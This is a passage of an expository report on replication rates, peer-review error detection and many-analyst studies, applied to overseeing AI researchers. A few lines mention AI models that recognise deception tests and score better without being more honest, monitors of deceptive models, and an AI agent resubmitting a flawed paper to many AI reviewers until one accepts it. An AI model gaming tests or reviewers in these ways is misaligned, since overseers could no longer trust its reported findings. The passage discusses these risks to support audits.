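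In the models so far, researchers keep the same methods. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath let the methods change in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). Their simulated laboratories differ in how much effort they put into each study. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Laboratories gain by publishing positive results, and new laboratories are most likely to copy the methods of those that gain most. Over many generations, effort declines and false findings multiply, even though nobody cheats or sets out to do poor work. Replication slows the decline but does not stop it.

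The result follows from rewarding laboratories for output, which careless work produces faster. It would weaken if careful laboratories gained enough from being right. A developer that promotes whichever AI agents or prompts yield the most positive findings would create the same kind of selection, and each generation might last days rather than the length of a career.

Copying can also go wrong when researchers do care about having good theories. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates between 20 and 200 scientists who try to learn the patterns in an artificial world with three to eight variables. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network trained on data she has collected or received from others. Scientists whose theories seem to perform badly copy parts of other scientists' theories, and the simulation varies how strongly they prefer theories that seem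 successful. Because Louis and Dubova built the world, they could compare how good each theory looked to the scientists with how good it actually was.

Across 2,301 simulations, theories looked better than they were, and the gap widened as the world became more complex. The gap appeared even when scientists didn't copy each other, but it grew when they strongly preferred to copy colleagues who seemed successful. This preference improved the actual performance of the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36), but it harmed the best quarter (−0.57) and barely changed the average (−0.05). Scientists who copied the same few colleagues ended up with similar theories and were less likely to find a better one. When Louis and Dubova used an algorithm to adjust the scientists' habits so that their theories looked as good as possible, the communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent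 success but only at the 32nd for actual success.

Copying the apparent leader is therefore not always a mistake, because it removes some very bad theories. That may matter more than finding an excellent theory when a single bad one could cause a disaster. The illusion arises because the scientists score a theory on the same data that shaped it. Machine learning researchers usually set aside data for testing, which would expose a theory that had memorised its training data. Held-out data would help much less if it came from the same narrow part of the world as the training data, because the theory might fail only elsewhere.

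### When more studies or more data do not help

*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) examines how much additional research can achieve when a field reduces each study to a verdict of significant or not significant. The multiplier for a significant result is again the power divided by the false-positive rate, or 16 for the tests above, so if one tested hypothesis in ten is true, 64% of significant findings are true. Larger samples can raise the power to at most 100%, so while the false-positive rate stays at 5%, the multiplier cannot exceed 20 and the share of significant findings that are true cannot exceed 69%.

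The multiplier can also shrink towards 1. At 1, a significant result is no evidence for the claim, and only 10% of significant findings are true. Two things can cause this, and neither requires bad faith. A hidden factor can produce the expected pattern whether or not the claim is true, and the larger an observational study is, the more certain it is to detect that pattern. A researcher can also keep trying new analyses until one comes out significant.

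Pollanen then let each generation of studies build on the one before. A follow-up hypothesis had a 10% chance of being true if the finding behind it was true, and no chance otherwise. With a multiplier of 7, and 2% of the first hypotheses true, the share of true findings is 12.5% in the first generation and 8.1%, 5.4% and 3.7% in the next three. Pollanen applied these numbers to the early search for genes behind common traits and diseases. The share keeps falling towards zero whenever the multiplier times the chance of a true follow-up is 1 or less. With a multiplier of 16, it settles at only 40%.

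Pollanen's main remedy is independent replication, because the multipliers of separate studies multiply. If a field accepts a claim only when two independent studies are both significant, a multiplier of 16 becomes 256, and the share of true findings in the first example rises from 64% to 97%. This works only if the studies do not share a flaw. The 69% ceiling comes from discarding everything in a study except its verdict, and researchers who use the full data can learn more from each study. The model of generations also leaves out the correction that comes from trying to build on a finding, since its researchers never doubt the original even when follow-ups repeatedly fail.

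Having all the data does not help if the measurements are biased. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang and Li, 2026) models each observation as the sum of a true value, random noise and a bias that changes slowly as the instrument drifts. Analysts who assume the instrument is stable take the average of the observations. The noise cancels out as data accumulate, but the bias does not, so the estimate approaches the true value plus the average bias.

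In their simplest simulation the true value is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the bias grows by 0.002 with each observation. After 100 observations the average bias is about 0.1, no larger than the expected random error, so the estimate still looks sound. After 1,000 the average bias is about 1.0 but the analysts' standard error is only 0.03, so they are far more certain of a much less accurate estimate.

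Zhang and Li stressed that standard checks on the leftover errors, such as their mean and variance, can look normal throughout. But this simulation hardly satisfies their central assumption, which is that nobody can detect the drift from the data. A plot of the 1,000 observations against time would show a clear upward trend, and analysts who knew that the true value was constant would suspect the instrument. In their real example, a long-running sky survey, the average colour of a group of stars changed steadily over the years. Zhang and Li attributed the change to the instruments because physics gives no reason for such stars to change colour together. In both cases, analysts can identify the problem using knowledge from outside the measurements. Such knowledge is harder to find for a test of whether AI models deceive their users. If newer models get better at recognising the test, their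 scores will improve even if they are no more honest.

### Conditions for converging on the truth

Every model here simplifies heavily, and none of them shows how often real communities go wrong. Together, however, they point to a set of conditions that one can look for in evidence about human or AI researchers. Communities in the models go wrong when they lack one or more of these:

1. **Continued testing of rivals.** Some researchers go on testing the less popular answer until the evidence against it is strong, and then they stop.
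2. **Informative tests.** A positive result is much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and there are enough data to tell the rival answers apart.
3. **Visible failures.** Negative results and corrections reach the people who use a claim, or those people know how many results are missing.
4. **Independent checks.** The studies that support a claim do not share a flaw that could produce the same result in all of them.
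5. **Fresh evidence.** Researchers judge a theory on data that did not shape it, including data from situations where it might fail.
6. **An outside standard.** Someone compares the measurements with something whose true value is known in another way.
7. **Rewards for being right.** Careful work and checking pay at least as well as a quick positive result.
8. **Consequences for earlier claims.** When later work built on a finding keeps failing, researchers go back and test the finding itself.

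## Replication projects: how many published findings hold up

Researchers measure how often published findings hold up by testing a sample of them again. The largest recent attempt is part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, a US defence research agency. By the most common measure, about half of the papers it tested held up.

### What SCORE tested and found

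*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) started with a random sample of 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals across business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Of these, 1,500 were eligible for replication. Research teams chose papers they had the skills and resources to repeat, and completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The final sample is therefore not random. Psychology's share grew from 24% to 35%, and nobody knows whether the studies that teams lacked the resources to repeat would have replicated more or less often.

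All of the claims were positive results. Each team wrote a plan, and independent reviewers and, where one was willing, an original author criticised it. The team then preregistered the plan, putting it on record before starting the replication. The replications usually had larger samples than the originals, with a median of 545 compared with 206.

The most common criterion for a successful replication is a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By that criterion, 49.3% of papers replicated with each paper weighted equally, and 55.1% of claims replicated with each claim weighted equally. For 40.4% of papers, the replications found no significant effect, and for 9.7% they found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and differences of this size could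 easily be due to chance.

The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Tyner and colleagues also tried twelve other measures of success, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A worked example shows why they differ so much. Take an original study of 206 people that finds a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people that finds 0.10, which are the median values in SCORE:

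| Measure of success | Papers that succeeded | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | 74.8% | Success |
| The results differ by no more than both studies' sampling error allows | 51% | Success, barely |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | 49.3% | Success |
| The replication's estimate lies within the original's margin of error | 39% | Failure |
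| The original's estimate lies within the replication's margin of error | 28.6% | Failure |

The most generous measure of replication success counts the original evidence again, all of which was positive. The strictest measure treats the original estimate as exact, so a replication fails if its result clearly differs from that estimate, even if it finds a stronger effect.

Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to averaging over such different measures. He argues that researchers doing a replication should ask the original study's questions again: whether they can still make the same claim by the same standard, and whether the effect is similar in size. In the example, they can still make the claim, but the effect is less than half as large. Reporting both answers is more informative than calling the replication a success or a failure.

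SCORE broadly agrees with older projects. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated about 100 psychology experiments, and a little over a third of the replications were significant. A 2016 project repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics, and 11 of the replications succeeded. In a cancer biology project that ended in 2021, the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers. Later work has also found frequent failures and much smaller effects, though the 2015 success rate now looks low for social science as a whole.

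### Getting the same numbers from the same data

Reproducing a result should be easier than replicating it, because reproduction needs no new data. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 papers for SCORE and found that data were available for only 24.0%. The team rebuilt some other datasets from public sources and checked 143 papers. They got exactly the published numbers for 53.6% of these and at least approximately the same numbers for 73.5%. They therefore confirmed the exact results of only about 77 of the 600 papers, mainly because they could not get the data for the rest.

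Results were reproduced much more often when papers shared code as well as data. In an earlier version of the analysis with slightly different totals, Miske and colleagues reported exactly reproducing 75% of papers with both data and code, 43% of those with only data, and 11% of those where analysts had to rebuild the dataset.

The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, found a similar pattern in newer work. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report that 67 teams checked 64 articles published in 2024 and 2025 in *Psychological Science*, a leading journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Most of the problems arose in the steps between the two, where researchers clean the data,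 exclude participants and construct variables. Fewer than half of the articles came with complete raw data or cleaning scripts.

The teams found coding or reporting errors in about 63% of articles. Most were minor, but about a quarter of all articles had a problem that could affect the estimates, their significance or their interpretation. Using the final data, the teams fully reproduced 87.5% of articles that had a clear guide to the files, compared with about half of those with an unclear guide or none. This difference may arise because careful researchers also write better guides.

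Many of these obstacles come from missing records. Developers of AI researchers could automatically save every script, exclusion and version of the data, which would give AI agents that reproduce papers far more information than most human checkers have.

### What a failed replication shows

Estimated effects should shrink somewhat when researchers repeat only positive results. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10. A study of 206 people has about a 30% chance of finding a significant positive effect, which requires an estimate of 0.14 or higher. The estimates that are significant average 0.18. Accurate replications would average 0.10, even though nobody had made a mistake. Statisticians call this shrinkage regression to the mean.

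SCORE's choice of positive results probably explains little of the shrinkage. Tyner and colleagues collected all the results in 200 of the papers, and 89.6% were already significant. Most of the selection must have happened earlier, when researchers decided what to analyse and report and journals decided what to publish.

Inflated original estimates also make replications look more sensitive than they are. The median replication in SCORE had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original estimate. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 people has only about a 65% chance of detecting it. Assume that 2.5% of false claims replicate by luck. A success rate of 49.3% then implies that about 48% of the original claims were true if replications detect nearly every true effect, but about 75% if they detect only 65% of true effects.

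*Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) concluded from calculations based on SCORE's sample sizes that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether the replication succeeded. Small effects were the hardest to judge. With a true correlation of 0.1, the usual significance test worked well only when the replication had about 2,200 participants, four times the median.

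They recommend estimating the effect from both studies together, correcting for the selection of original studies with statistically significant results. When they reanalysed SCORE this way, the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. Depending on the method, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs. Many of the effects that failed to replicate may therefore be real but small, but the methods assume that both studies measured the same true effect.

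That assumption can fail, because no replication is exact. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why the original effect occurred. Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often blame such differences. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, tested how much these differences matter by repeating psychology experiments in many places. Taylor reports in *Half the Time, Psychology Results Not Reproducible* that about half of the experiments failed to replicate and that differences between the study populations did not explain the failures. This is evidence against the explanation in general, but it cannot rule it out for a particular study.

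In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) give a more hopeful reading. They ask how often studies get the direction of an effect right, rather than whether the effect exists, because few effects are exactly zero. Using about 180,000 studies from many fields, they estimated how much of the variation in results was noise and adjusted for publication bias. In their model, a result that only just reaches significance has a 30% to 44% chance of being significant again in an exact replication, but at least an 81% chance of having the right direction. Across all significant results, the direction is right at least 96% of the time. A low replication rate therefore does not show that most findings are false.

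SCORE's results are worse than this model predicts. For significant claims in SCORE papers, the model implies that 73% of exact replications would succeed, but only about half of the papers replicated, even though most replications were larger than the original studies. Replications of 9.7% of papers found a significant effect in the opposite direction, which chance cannot easily explain because it would produce that result at most 2.5% of the time. Differences in setting may account for part of the gap, and so may researchers' habit of trying analyses until one is significant, because the model assumes unbiased estimates. Van Zwet and colleagues are optimistic only about research that there is no particular reason to distrust.

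Getting the direction of an effect right may also not be enough. If a monitoring system catches deceptive AI models only slightly more often than chance, a study that overstates this benefit still has the direction right, but a developer who relied on its estimate could release a dangerous model.

A successful replication can also share a flaw with the original. SCORE's teams used original materials where they could, which made the comparison fairer but the check less independent.

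### Whether reforms have raised replication rates

Since about 2015, many journals and researchers have adopted preregistration, data sharing and larger samples. The clearest gains are in reproduction. In 2026, *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, by Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, reported checks of 110 articles published in leading journals in 2022 and 2023. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, puts the reproduction rate for these articles at 85%, compared with 53.6% in SCORE.

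The improvement is probably smaller than that. Economics and political science already did better than other fields in SCORE, with exact reproduction rates of about 66%, and leading journals are more likely to demand data and code. Newer papers in SCORE shared data more often, but according to the earlier version of Miske and colleagues' paper, analysts who had the data were no more likely to reproduce a paper from the end of the period than one from the beginning.

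Replication rates show no such gain so far. SCORE found no significant trend between 2009 and 2018, although most of that period came too early for the reforms to have had much effect. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects and found no overall improvement over time. The comparison mixes fields and methods, so it could easily miss a modest change. The paper also found signs that replication projects may selectively report extreme results, which would make any trend harder to see.

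The best-known experiment in favour of reform is disputed. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had used preregistration, large samples and open materials to make 16 new discoveries, and that 86% of the replications succeeded. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, partly because it had wrongly stated that the main analyses were preregistered. The replications still suggest that high replication rates are possible, but the project cannot show that the reforms caused them because it had no comparison group of laboratories working without these practices.

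Preregistration also works only if researchers follow their plans and disclose when they do not. In the project with *Psychological Science*, three quarters of the articles included a preregistered study. Of these, 84% departed from the plan in some way, and 40.5% of those that departed disclosed none of the changes. More than 90% of the plans specified the main outcome and the statistical model, but fewer than half specified how the researchers would clean the data. It is therefore too early to say that reforms have failed, but there is no good evidence yet that they have raised replication rates across a field.

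### Predicting which claims will replicate

Researchers can tell in advance, to some extent, which findings are weak, so they could save replications for the doubtful ones. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects in which experts bet on the results of replications. The betting markets correctly predicted the results for 73% of the 103 findings.

Automated methods have been less consistent. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* describes a public competition run in 2025 and 2026 by the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that led SCORE's replication work. Each team estimated the probability that each claim would replicate. The organisers scored the forecasts by the average squared difference from the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a team that answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

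| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points higher than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

By the second round, the methods could clearly separate strong claims from weak ones. In the third, which used claims about health behaviour, the methods could still rank the claims but overestimated the strength of those they rated highest. The results probably overstate how well the methods work, because they count only each team's best model, which the organisers could identify only after the outcomes were known.

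Forecasts like these help in choosing what to check first, but they are a poor substitute for checking. Even in the second round, about a fifth of the top-rated claims failed. A developer that retested only the findings its forecasting model rated low would never discover which findings the model had wrongly rated high, so the developer should choose some of the retests at random.

### From finding errors to dropping them

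Replication projects measure how much error has built up in a literature and how well a determined effort can find it. SCORE's results appeared between 8 and 17 years after the papers it tested, and other researchers could rely on the weak papers throughout that time. Replication projects do not measure whether researchers change their minds or stop citing a claim after it fails to replicate, but there is separate evidence on that.

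Disclosure is becoming easier. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* is a public atlas of replication and reproduction attempts for more than 4,700 findings, though its coverage is incomplete. But someone still has to check the findings, which can take decades even for a famous result. A 2002 study, since cited more than 2,100 times, found that people did better on a set of tasks with imposed deadlines than with deadlines they set themselves. In August 2026, in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson discussed a failed replication and reported evidence of fraud in the original study's data. One of the replicators had held the data files since 2006.

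A developer could audit its AI researchers much sooner by having a separate team retest a random sample of their findings every month, with enough data to detect effects well below the reported size. To learn whether errors were being corrected, it would have to track how many later projects kept using findings that had failed the retest.

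## Experiments on peer review: how many errors reviewers catch

Most journals and conferences use peer review, in which a few experts read a paper before publication and advise whether to accept it. Errors they catch at this stage are easier to correct because few people have built on them yet. To test peer review, researchers have planted known errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers reported. In the main trials of this kind, reviewers found on average between a quarter and a third of the major errors. Researchers have also had two separate committees judge the same papers. At a leading machine learning conference, the two committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them.

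Reviewers help editors select papers, suggest improvements to authors, look for errors and occasionally expose fraud. Experiments that plant errors in papers measure only how well reviewers find mistakes, and experiments that give the same papers to two committees measure only how consistently reviewers select papers. Neither design shows whether review improves papers or exposes fraud.

### Trials with planted errors

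In a planted-error trial, researchers add known mistakes to a paper, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, and send it to a journal's reviewers. They can then calculate what share of the planted errors each reviewer found. This is impossible with an ordinary submission, because nobody has a complete list of its errors.

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number. In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues reported a similar test with an invented manuscript. Their 203 reviewers found about a third of its ten major errors, and 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

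The largest trial involved about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials and added nine major and five minor errors to each (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). They later reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

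Between the first and second papers, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others received a self-taught course. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 errors and the self-taught group found 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. About six months later, the benefit was no longer clear.

These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. One participant in a *BMJ* experiment later wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. But early stopping is unlikely to be the main reason the counts are low. If it were, reviewers who recommended rejection should have reported fewer errors than the others, and in the *BMJ* trial they reported more. Over 60% of them spotted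 the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Reviewers were better at the overall verdict than at finding individual errors. Even without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. But that paper had nine major errors, which gave each reviewer nine chances to notice that something was wrong. If reviewers have a 30% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, 96% of them will find at least one of the nine, but only 30% will find the error in a paper with a single major one.

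Planted errors are also in the paper's text, where a careful reader could in principle find them, while many natural errors are in the data or code, which reviewers seldom have. A reviewer who read only the paper would have almost no chance of noticing that test questions had leaked into a model's training data, as in the earlier example. The trials probably overstate how well peer review catches errors of this kind.

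### Whether the picture has changed since

The *BMJ* reviewers did their work before 2004, and nobody seems to have run a larger trial of this kind with human reviewers since. Cochrane's systematic review *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) found ten randomised trials of training and concluded that it may have little or no effect on the quality of review. Only one of the ten provided evidence on error detection. It is almost certainly the *BMJ* trial, because it had 418 reviewers, the same number that *Keep calm and carry on* (2022) gives for the smallest group to review any of the three *BMJ* papers.

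Reviewers have caught more errors when given a narrower task. When early-career researchers used an online tool to check reports of medical trials, they identified 86% of the items that authors had reported incompletely, while the journals' usual reviewers identified 20%. They also caught 61% of cases in which authors had switched the main outcome, compared with 11%, but they raised more false alarms. Emailing reviewers a reminder to use a checklist had little or no effect in the trials that Cochrane examined, so the gain probably comes from assigning someone specifically to check.

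Journals could also measure their own reviewers' error detection with test manuscripts, which *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* (2023) suggests as part of training. This would be a nuisance for a busy journal, but a developer could do it much more easily with AI reviewers by regularly slipping papers with new planted errors into their queue.

### What extra reviewers add

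Journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper, and together they can find more errors than one reviewer would. If three reviewers each independently find 30% of the errors, together they find about 66% (1 − 0.7³). If they all miss the same errors, three reviewers find no more than one does.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that 30% of errors are conspicuous and each reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting any one of them, but only a 4.3% chance of spotting each of the rest. A single reviewer still finds 30% of all errors, but extra reviewers now add much less:

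| Share of errors found by at least one reviewer | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally hard to find | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| Some conspicuous, most obscure | 30% | 39% | 55% |

In the *BMJ* trial, some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers, and Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to rely on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context. Three reviewers therefore probably find less than 66% of the errors, though the published averages don't show how much less.

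Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They found that the criticisms of two human reviewers overlapped by only 3%, compared with 21% for two AI reviewers. Human reviewers therefore notice different things, but two reviewers who make entirely different criticisms can still both miss a paper's most serious error.

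Reviewers can also share a bias that makes all of them less careful with the same papers. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues tested this with two versions of an invented trial report that differed only in whether the treatment worked. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that each version contained five subtle errors and that more than 200 reviewers took part. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* (2010) reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors when the report showed no difference between treatments, but 0.41 when it showed a benefit. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although the wording was identical.

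On average, a reviewer found 17% of the errors in the negative paper and 8% in the positive one. Even if reviewers were independent apart from their shared preference for positive results, three of them would together find about 43% of the errors in the negative paper and 23% in the positive one. Adding reviewers with the same preference would not remove this difference. The preference also compounds publication bias, because reviewers check positive results less carefully.

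### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the organisers randomly chose 170 of 1,678 papers for this and split the reviewers at random between the committees. They assigned the area chairs, who oversee the reviews of each paper, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process and that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 25.9%.

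Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. Neither committee knew that a second copy existed. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.

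The disagreement looks worse among the accepted papers alone. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 were on both lists, so about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The 2014 result was similar, but so few papers were accepted that the share both committees would accept could plausibly have been anywhere from 38% to 64%.

Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of papers with split decisions to explain them, the chairs said in 48% of responses that the paper could have been either accepted or rejected. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted unless it had a fatal flaw. It rejected only four papers for that reason, so few of the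 203 disagreements arose because only one committee had caught a decisive error.

The experiment may slightly exaggerate the inconsistency, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores. But a newer estimate for ICLR, another large machine learning conference, is similar. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate second committees and estimated that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. The method somewhat understated the disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, so the true rate at ICLR may be higher.

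### Noise and shared bias

Comparing two committees' decisions on the same papers reveals noise, the differences that depend on who happens to review a paper, but it can't reveal a bias that both committees share. For example, Cortes and Lawrence describe committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain, which would lead them to agree perfectly but choose badly.

The same problem affects their analysis of the 2014 scores. They separated each score into a part that all the reviewers of a paper share, a part for how generous the reviewer generally is, and a part for the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The shared part and the individual opinions had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27. They call the shared part objective quality, but it would also include any mistake that reviewers tend to share.

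To test whether the scores measured anything useful, Cortes and Lawrence compared them with citations seven years later. Scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers. The researchers concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. The result is weak evidence about whether reviewers catch errors, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and because citations measure influence rather than truth.

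Cortes and Lawrence argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same type of paper does not lose out every time. This variation protects good ideas, and many of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 soon appeared elsewhere. But it also gives false claims more chances. A flawed paper with a 15% chance of acceptance at each attempt has a 48% chance of being accepted at least once in four attempts. At the same odds, an AI agent that could submit the paper to twenty AI reviewers in an afternoon would have a 96% chance of at least one acceptance, unless each reviewer could see the earlier rejections.

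### Whether review improves papers

Reviewers who miss errors may still make a paper better. Comparisons of medical trial reports before and after review show that most of the changes reviewers asked for improved the reporting. Authors explained more clearly how they had assigned patients to treatments, for example, or toned down conclusions to match the results. But the changes were relatively few, and many important omissions remained. Some requests did harm, most often those for unplanned analyses, which give researchers more chances to find a significant result by luck.

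Specialists seem to help more than general training does. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), a meta-analysis, found only 22 randomised trials and concluded that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript. An extra review against reporting guidelines may also bring small improvements, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (2015).

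Fraud is harder for reviewers to catch, because a dishonest author can make up data that fit the paper. The overview *Peer Review* (2012) describes peer review as inept at identifying fraudulent manuscripts and cites two fabricated stem cell papers that *Science* published.

### Checking after publication

Readers can keep looking for errors after a paper is published. On PubPeer, a website that opened in 2012, anyone can comment on a published paper, and many people do so anonymously. Commenters have exposed many duplicated or altered images, which readers can find without the original data. But commenters choose which papers to read, so the number of comments does not measure how common errors are.

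Systematic checks give a better idea of how much reviewers miss. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (2015) examined 100 published trial reports for statements that contradicted one another or were mathematically impossible. The 50 unretracted reports contained 131 such discrepancies. At least half of these reports had none, but about a quarter had five or more. Readers can find such errors using only the paper, but even people who know that a report contains discrepancies have difficulty spotting them.

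Software can catch some errors. Akst reports in *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed* (2017) that the anaesthetist John Carlisle used a statistical method to screen 5,087 trials published between 2000 and 2015. About 80 raised concern, and more than half of those very likely had errors in key data. A developer could run similar checks on every paper its AI researchers produce, including those that no reviewer would choose to read closely. The checks would catch only errors that can be detected from the reported numbers.

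## Experiments on shared error: many analysts and many models

A second check helps only if the second checker can notice what the first one missed. For human researchers, the closest experimental evidence comes from many-analyst studies, in which separate teams use the same data to answer the same question. For AI models, researchers can measure shared error directly by giving many models questions with known answers and counting how often they get the same questions wrong. Models share many of their errors, and the most accurate models seem to share the most. It is harder to establish whether human researchers share fewer, because the correct answers in many-analyst studies are unknown.

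### Many teams, one data set

In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams tested whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly triple the odds.

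In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions. Each team had to test nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. Figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, show that 84% of teams said yes to one hypothesis and 6% to some others, but on five of the nine between 22% and 37% said yes. These yes-or-no answers somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because many teams had produced similar maps of brain activity and differed mainly in where they drew the line between active and inactive.

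Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and the teams' estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. The decisions that Breznau's group identified in the teams' work explained less than 5% of the variation. George Borjas and Breznau later found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects. A field whose members mostly hold the same political views could therefore produce results biased in one direction without anyone noticing.

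Organisers may have chosen these questions because they expected disagreement. The SCORE programme, which also ran the large replication project, avoided this by drawing a random sample of 100 published studies. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts reanalysed the original data behind one claim from each study. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

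The analysts agreed less about the size of effects. Of their estimates, 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% came within 0.20. Estimates from experiments fell within 0.05 more often (44%) than those from observational studies (28%), which usually leave the analyst more choices. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no closer to the original results than the others.

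For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst supported the original conclusion. If each reanalysis had the same 74% chance of supporting it, five analysts would all agree with the original for only about 22% of claims. Some claims evidently hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while support for others depends heavily on who does the analysis.

### What the spread of results can and cannot show

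A wide spread of results is a reason to trust any single analysis less. It also means that the analysts did not all make the same choices, so combining their results may cancel some of their errors. But the spread does not show how much error they share.

Suppose each analyst's error has a part that all analysts share, with variance s, and a part of her own, with variance w. The correlation between two analysts' errors is then

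s / (s + w).

Suppose each estimate's error is the sum of a shared error with variance s and an independent error with variance w. The spread of the estimates depends only on w, because the shared error moves every estimate by the same amount. If w is 1, the correlation between the errors of two estimates is 0.09 when s is 0.1 and 0.9 when s is 9, but the expected spread is the same in both cases.

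The SCORE analysts worked with the original data, so a flaw in how the first researchers collected them would have misled every analyst. This may partly explain why 74% of reanalyses supported the original conclusion, while only about half of the papers in SCORE's replication project held up when teams collected new data. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different samples of studies.

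Agreement can also come from shared expectations. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed infrared-light measurements of brain activity. They agreed more on hypotheses that earlier research strongly supported. When the support was weaker, they mostly rejected effects that the organisers expected to be real. The teams may have agreed more on the well-supported hypotheses because those effects were easier to detect, or because they knew what to expect.

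### AI agents as the analysts

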